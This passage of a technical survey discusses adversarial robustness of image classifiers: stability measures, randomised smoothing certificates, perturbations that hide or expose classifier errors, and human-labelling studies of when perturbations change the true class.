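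The benchmark uses 100 noisy copies of each image, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of images but too few to judge a single image. Even if an image keeps the same label in all 100 copies, its label could still change about 3% of the time. The benchmark also provides little information about the effect of the regularisation strength λ, because it tests TRADES only at λ = 6.

### APEX and typical inputs

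Noise can also show which inputs a network classifies most securely. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a network's internal activations instead of its input, and repeats the calculation up to 1,000 times per image. An image's "escape noise" is the smallest noise level at which the network gives its original label in no more than half of the runs. Like S, escape noise can be measured without the true label.

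They compared escape noise with two measures of how typical an image is. The memorisation score is how much the chance of classifying an image correctly drops when the image is left out of training, so it is high for unusual images. The consistency score is high for images that fit the general pattern of their class. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, typical images had higher escape noise. Adding noise to the input gave a similar relationship.

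A test set with many unusual images may therefore give a lower S for the same network, so networks with different λ need to be tested on the same images. The study does not test this inference, which extends a finding about random noise to worst-case perturbations.

It also provides no evidence about how λ affects stability, since Ren and colleagues neither used adversarial training nor varied λ. Even if they had, escape noise would be hard to compare between networks trained with different λ. In a ReLU network, one can double a layer's activations and halve the weights applied to them without changing the network's output. Noise of a given size in that layer then has half the effect, so escape noise can rise while S stays the same. This rescaling does not change the effect of noise added to the input.

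The same caution applies to their finding that escape noise falls as the share of random labels in the training data rises. They found no consistent relationship for input noise.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise cannot prove that a network is stable, but it can turn the network into a different classifier whose stability is provable. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each with a base classifier f, and returns the most common label. Call this voting classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

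(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the vote. Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

For example, let σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof uses the linear example in reverse. Moving the input by a distance r moves the centre of the noise by r/σ standard deviations. Among base classifiers that give the winning label 90% of the time at x, the probability of that label falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. It falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below 1.28σ, or 0.32 when σ = 0.25. The noise can reveal this distance because it is much larger, with a typical length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, or 43 times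 the certified radius.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. Within the radius, f may change its label well before the edge, and it may even disagree with the vote on the original image. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, also describes the guarantee as applying to the smoothed classifier. This distinction answers an objection by Sutton and colleagues, who argue that certificates based on random noise need exponentially many samples. Finding a rare label change in f may take that many, but certifying g does not require finding one.

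The guarantee also covers wrong votes. If 90% of the noisy copies of a dog picture receive the label "cat", the theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.32 can change that label. The share of all inputs with a certified radius of at least r is therefore a lower bound on the S of g at that radius, as it is for an ordinary network checked by a deterministic verifier. Published results usually count only the correct votes, which gives a lower bound on R. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report a bound of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a natural accuracy of 67%. The same program also computes radii for the errors, so reporting S would need no extra calculation.

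On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.32 guarantees stability in the maximum norm only for changes of less than about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel value, which is small compared with the usual ε of eight levels.

In practice the program must estimate p_A from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* follows the usual procedure, which uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and a separate 10,000 to estimate its probability. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance of error and abstains if the lower bound on p_A is below one half. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the largest radius it can certify with σ = 0.25 is about 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise this only to 0.95. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation nearly tenfold by following the noise through a linear approximation of the network.

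The theorem also does not cover a weakness caused by sampling. An attacker within the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie, and a program that uses few copies then often abstains.

The base classifier normally needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier method with and without such training. For perturbations whose absolute pixel changes sum to at most 0.5, certified accuracy is 69.8% with it and 10.2% without it. Without the training, certified accuracy stays near 10% even when the limit is raised to 3. A vote that gave almost every image the same label would produce this pattern, and its S would be close to 100%.

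The noise level σ has a similar effect to λ, because more noise makes larger radii certifiable but lowers accuracy. However, a user can change σ without retraining the network. The S of a voting classifier therefore depends on the noise in the vote as well as the network's training, and cannot by itself show how strongly a regularisation term acted.

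## Cases in which a stable prediction is wrong

A label that stays the same under every permitted perturbation can still be wrong. The classifier may have mislabelled the original input, in which case it repeats the mistake on every perturbed version. Or the original label may be right, but a permitted perturbation changes the input's true class, so the same label is wrong for the perturbed input.

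### Mistakes that a perturbation can hide

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) studies "hypocritical examples", in which a small perturbation makes a classifier correctly label an input that it originally misclassified. Attackers usually try to do the reverse and turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

A perturbation that corrects a classifier's predictions can hide its faults from a tester. Suppose a company tests a classifier on images from the internet before putting it to use. A "false friend" who wants a poor classifier to pass can post faintly altered images for the company to collect. Staff who check the test set will catch wrong labels but probably not altered pixels, and the mistakes return once the classifier is used on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, such perturbations raised the measured accuracy of an ordinary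 18-layer network from 94.4% to 100%. They also raised that of a network trained on random labels from 9.8% to 100%.

A false friend cannot hide a stable error, because no permitted perturbation changes its label. That is useful, but it becomes a drawback when the person altering the input really wants to help. Tao and colleagues mention work on objects designed to be easier for classifiers to recognise, but no design within the perturbation set could correct a stable error.

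### How firm are wrong labels?

Tao and colleagues call 1 − S the "stability risk" and split it into the boundary error and the share of inputs that are both misclassified and unstable. The second part does not affect robust accuracy (R), so training that minimises only the robust error does not directly make wrong predictions more stable, whereas the TRADES penalty applies to misclassified inputs too.

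Let F be the accuracy that a tester would see after a false friend had corrected every error that a permitted perturbation can correct. The remaining errors, 1 − F, include all the stable ones, and so

R ≤ S ≤ R + (1 − F).

This is usually a tighter limit than R + (1 − A). In the earlier example of 100 inputs, S is 62% and R + (1 − A) is 70%. If a false friend could correct 6 of the 8 unstable errors, F would be 86% and the limit on S would be 64%.

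Tao and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 using TRADES and measured A, R and F for them. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| λ | A | R | F | Share of errors corrected | Range of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 48.3% | 98.9% | 91% | 48.3–49.4% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 53.3% | 95.8% | 77% | 53.3–57.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 52.8% | 90.2% | 60% | 52.8–62.6% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 47.8% | 79.3% | 39% | 47.8–68.5% |

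These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose figures imply that about 90% of errors are stable under TRADES at λ = 6. At the same λ and ε, Tao and colleagues could correct 74.5% of their network's errors, so at most 25.5% were stable. The architectures differ, but the direction of the attack more likely explains such a large gap. Tao and colleagues moved each misclassified image towards its true class, whereas standard PGD moves it away. They also found that misclassified images were much easier to push into the true class than into other classes, so an attack that avoids the true class misses the most likely label change.

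This casts doubt on the claim that wider networks have lower S. As calculated earlier, the order of Wu and colleagues' width-1 and width-10 networks reverses if the same share of each network's errors is stable and that share is below 74% under TRADES, or below 26% under ordinary adversarial training. In Tao and colleagues' networks, the stable share was at most 25.5% and 19%, below both thresholds. Attacking the predicted labels of Wu and colleagues' original networks would show whether their order does reverse.

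The evidence for an effect of λ is stronger. Between λ = 1 and λ = 5, S rises from at most 49.4% to at least 53.3%, assuming PGD measured R accurately. From λ = 5 to λ = 100, R falls by 5.5 points, so any further rise in S must come from stable errors. The greater stability of the errors hardly helps a tester, because the number of errors also grows. A false friend could inflate the measured accuracy by 13.8 points at λ = 5 and by 13.5 points at λ = 100.

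Tao and colleagues also designed a penalty against false friends. It has the same form as the TRADES penalty, but x' is the perturbed input with the lowest loss for the true label. At λ = 40, it gave about the same natural accuracy as TRADES at λ = 6. Compared with TRADES, it raised the share of images with errors that a false friend could not correct from 4.8% to 5.8%, but it lowered R from 53.3% to 40.8%, which makes it a poor choice when ordinary attacks are also expected.

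Perfect stability is not a general property of untrained networks, although Wu and colleagues explained the decline of S during training by the perfect stability of a network that initially gives every image the same label. Tao and colleagues' untrained network with 28 layers and width 10 had R = 0.3% and F = 40.6% on average, so its S was at most about 60%. The same calculation gives at most 0.4% for an untrained fully connected network.

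### Perturbations that change the true label

Even a perfectly accurate classifier can be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits, then checked whether classifiers changed their labels too. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist large perturbations.

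They made the altered digits in three ways.

- To change few pixels, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and found the one closest to the original. It grouped the differing pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to select a convincing result. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
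- To limit the change to each pixel, a program blended the original towards an image of a chosen digit, such as a 1 towards a 7. The limit ε was 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- One of the researchers altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. All labellers gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

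| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels, automated | 55% |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then compared the classifiers' labels with the new human labels, using only the automated examples that had changed people's answers. Binary-ABS in the table is another robust digit classifier.

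| Classifier | R at ε = 0.3 | R at ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The agreement percentages are based on few images, but both robust classifiers had much lower agreement than the ordinary one. In a separate series of networks, training with a larger ε lowered agreement further, and even training below ε = 0.1 had some effect.

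A formal proof of robustness does not prevent this failure. One network was proven to have an R of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples at that size, including those that people now read differently, and agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

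The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even where the correct answer changes. For 88% of those 50 digits, some permitted perturbation changes the human label. A classifier that always agreed with the labellers would change its answer on that 88%, so its S and R on the 50 digits could be at most 12%. Diochnos and colleagues had raised this objection to both measures in theory, and the digits show that it matters at values of ε that researchers have used.

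A network with a low S can also keep a label that has become wrong. The network trained with PGD at ε = 0.2 had an R of only 6% at ε = 0.3, yet it was more likely than the ordinary network to keep its label when the true digit changed. The perturbation that makes an input unstable may be meaningless to people, so a network that changes its label under invisible noise can still keep it when a 3 becomes a 5.

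### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use "overly robust" features to explain how a network can ignore such changes and still classify ordinary test digits well. These features predict the label in the dataset and withstand large perturbations, but they do not define the label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, but people do not identify an 8 by how many bright pixels it has.

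Their mathematical example has two classes, −1 and +1. Feature x₁ is −0.5 or +0.5, and its sign defines the true class. Feature x₂ is −1 or +1 and usually matches the true class in the dataset, because whoever prepared the data removed unusual cases. The simplified version here uses a match rate of 99% and omits the full example's small amount of label noise and many weak features. One classifier uses the sign of x₁ and another uses the sign of x₂.

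| Classifier | A | R at ε = 0.4 | S at ε = 0.4 | R at ε = 0.99 | S at ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses x₂ | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

At ε = 0.99, R and S both favour the classifier that uses the wrong feature, x₂. A perturbation of that size can always reverse x₁, which also reverses the true label, but it can never reverse x₂. At ε = 0.4, no perturbation changes the true label, and A and R correctly favour the classifier that uses x₁. Outside the cleaned dataset, x₂ might match the true class only slightly more than half the time, and the accuracy of the classifier that uses it would fall sharply.

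If x₂ is known to be irrelevant, one remedy is to vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent for digits by rotating and shifting the training images as well as perturbing their pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Do people still recognise attacked photographs?

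The digit experiments used a much larger ε than is usual for photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides the most relevant evidence at the usual ε. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the team's best network misclassified under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

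The labellers averaged about 64% accuracy on 2,629 of the attacked images. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. The team's scaling laws, extrapolated from many training runs, also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. The labellers also made mistakes on the original images, so the attack did not cause every failure.

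Removing the invalid images raises the network's R from 73.7% to 79.5%. This correction favours the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among its failures. For some of the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, an allowed perturbation may also change the true label, so that keeping the original label would be a mistake. The study therefore shows that S and R can penalise a network for changing its label when people would too, but not how often a network keeps a label that it should change.

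Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives two more examples at 8/255. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, saw an attacked image of a house as a road and an attacked image of the sea as a mountain. The classifier gave the same answers. Two selected images are not enough to estimate how common such cases are.

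Other recent studies used images outside the usual perturbation set. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people easily notice alterations made by attacks with no fixed size limit. But a person can notice an alteration and still see the same object. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 people labelled 19,952 artificial digits near the boundaries between networks' classes. Their answers varied, so some inputs near a boundary may have no single true label for a classifier to keep.

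Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels, with ten judgements per image. Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed for it, while the majority choice of an image's other viewers matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because a person's choice always matches exactly one of the two disagreeing networks. Results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are therefore better evidence. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people, and the more robust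 of them did not agree significantly more often.

### Choosing ε by meaning

Researchers have often chosen the perturbation bound ε by looking at perturbed images. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes CIFAR-10 perturbations of 16 brightness levels as barely detectable, and the class as hard to recognise at 30 levels. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats 8 levels as safe and rejects 32 because perturbations of that size often change the true label. At 16 levels, it seeks stability only under perturbations that leave the true label unchanged.

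*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* cites earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An ε that looks safe in attacks on an ordinary network may therefore be too large for a robust one.

No simple distance can solve the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph at the same Euclidean distance from the original. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, and the other contains noise that nobody would notice. Any ε large enough to include the noise also includes the pineapple. They prove that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

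S is still a sound measure when ε is small enough that true labels do not change. A perfect classifier then scores 100%, and a stable prediction cannot become wrong through a change in the true label. Stable errors are still possible, but low natural accuracy is a warning sign. In Tao and colleagues' TRADES runs, S could be as high as 68.5% at λ = 100, which is higher than the maximum possible at λ = 5. But natural accuracy at λ = 100 was 65.8%, so the network mislabelled about a third of the images. If S were 68.5%, subtracting R would give stable errors on 20.7% of all images.

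On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, true labels appear to change for so few images that this defence works for large differences in S. It is weaker when the most robust networks differ by only a few points, because invalid images could account for the whole difference.

The defence also applies only inside the perturbation set. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports that robust networks respond too little to changes much larger than the ε used in training. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against large ones that leave a network's label unchanged. Testers can examine both sides of the limit by asking people to label a sample of inputs perturbed at several values of ε. The sample should include perturbations designed to change the human label, because those designed to change the network's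 label will not reveal the labels that it wrongly keeps.
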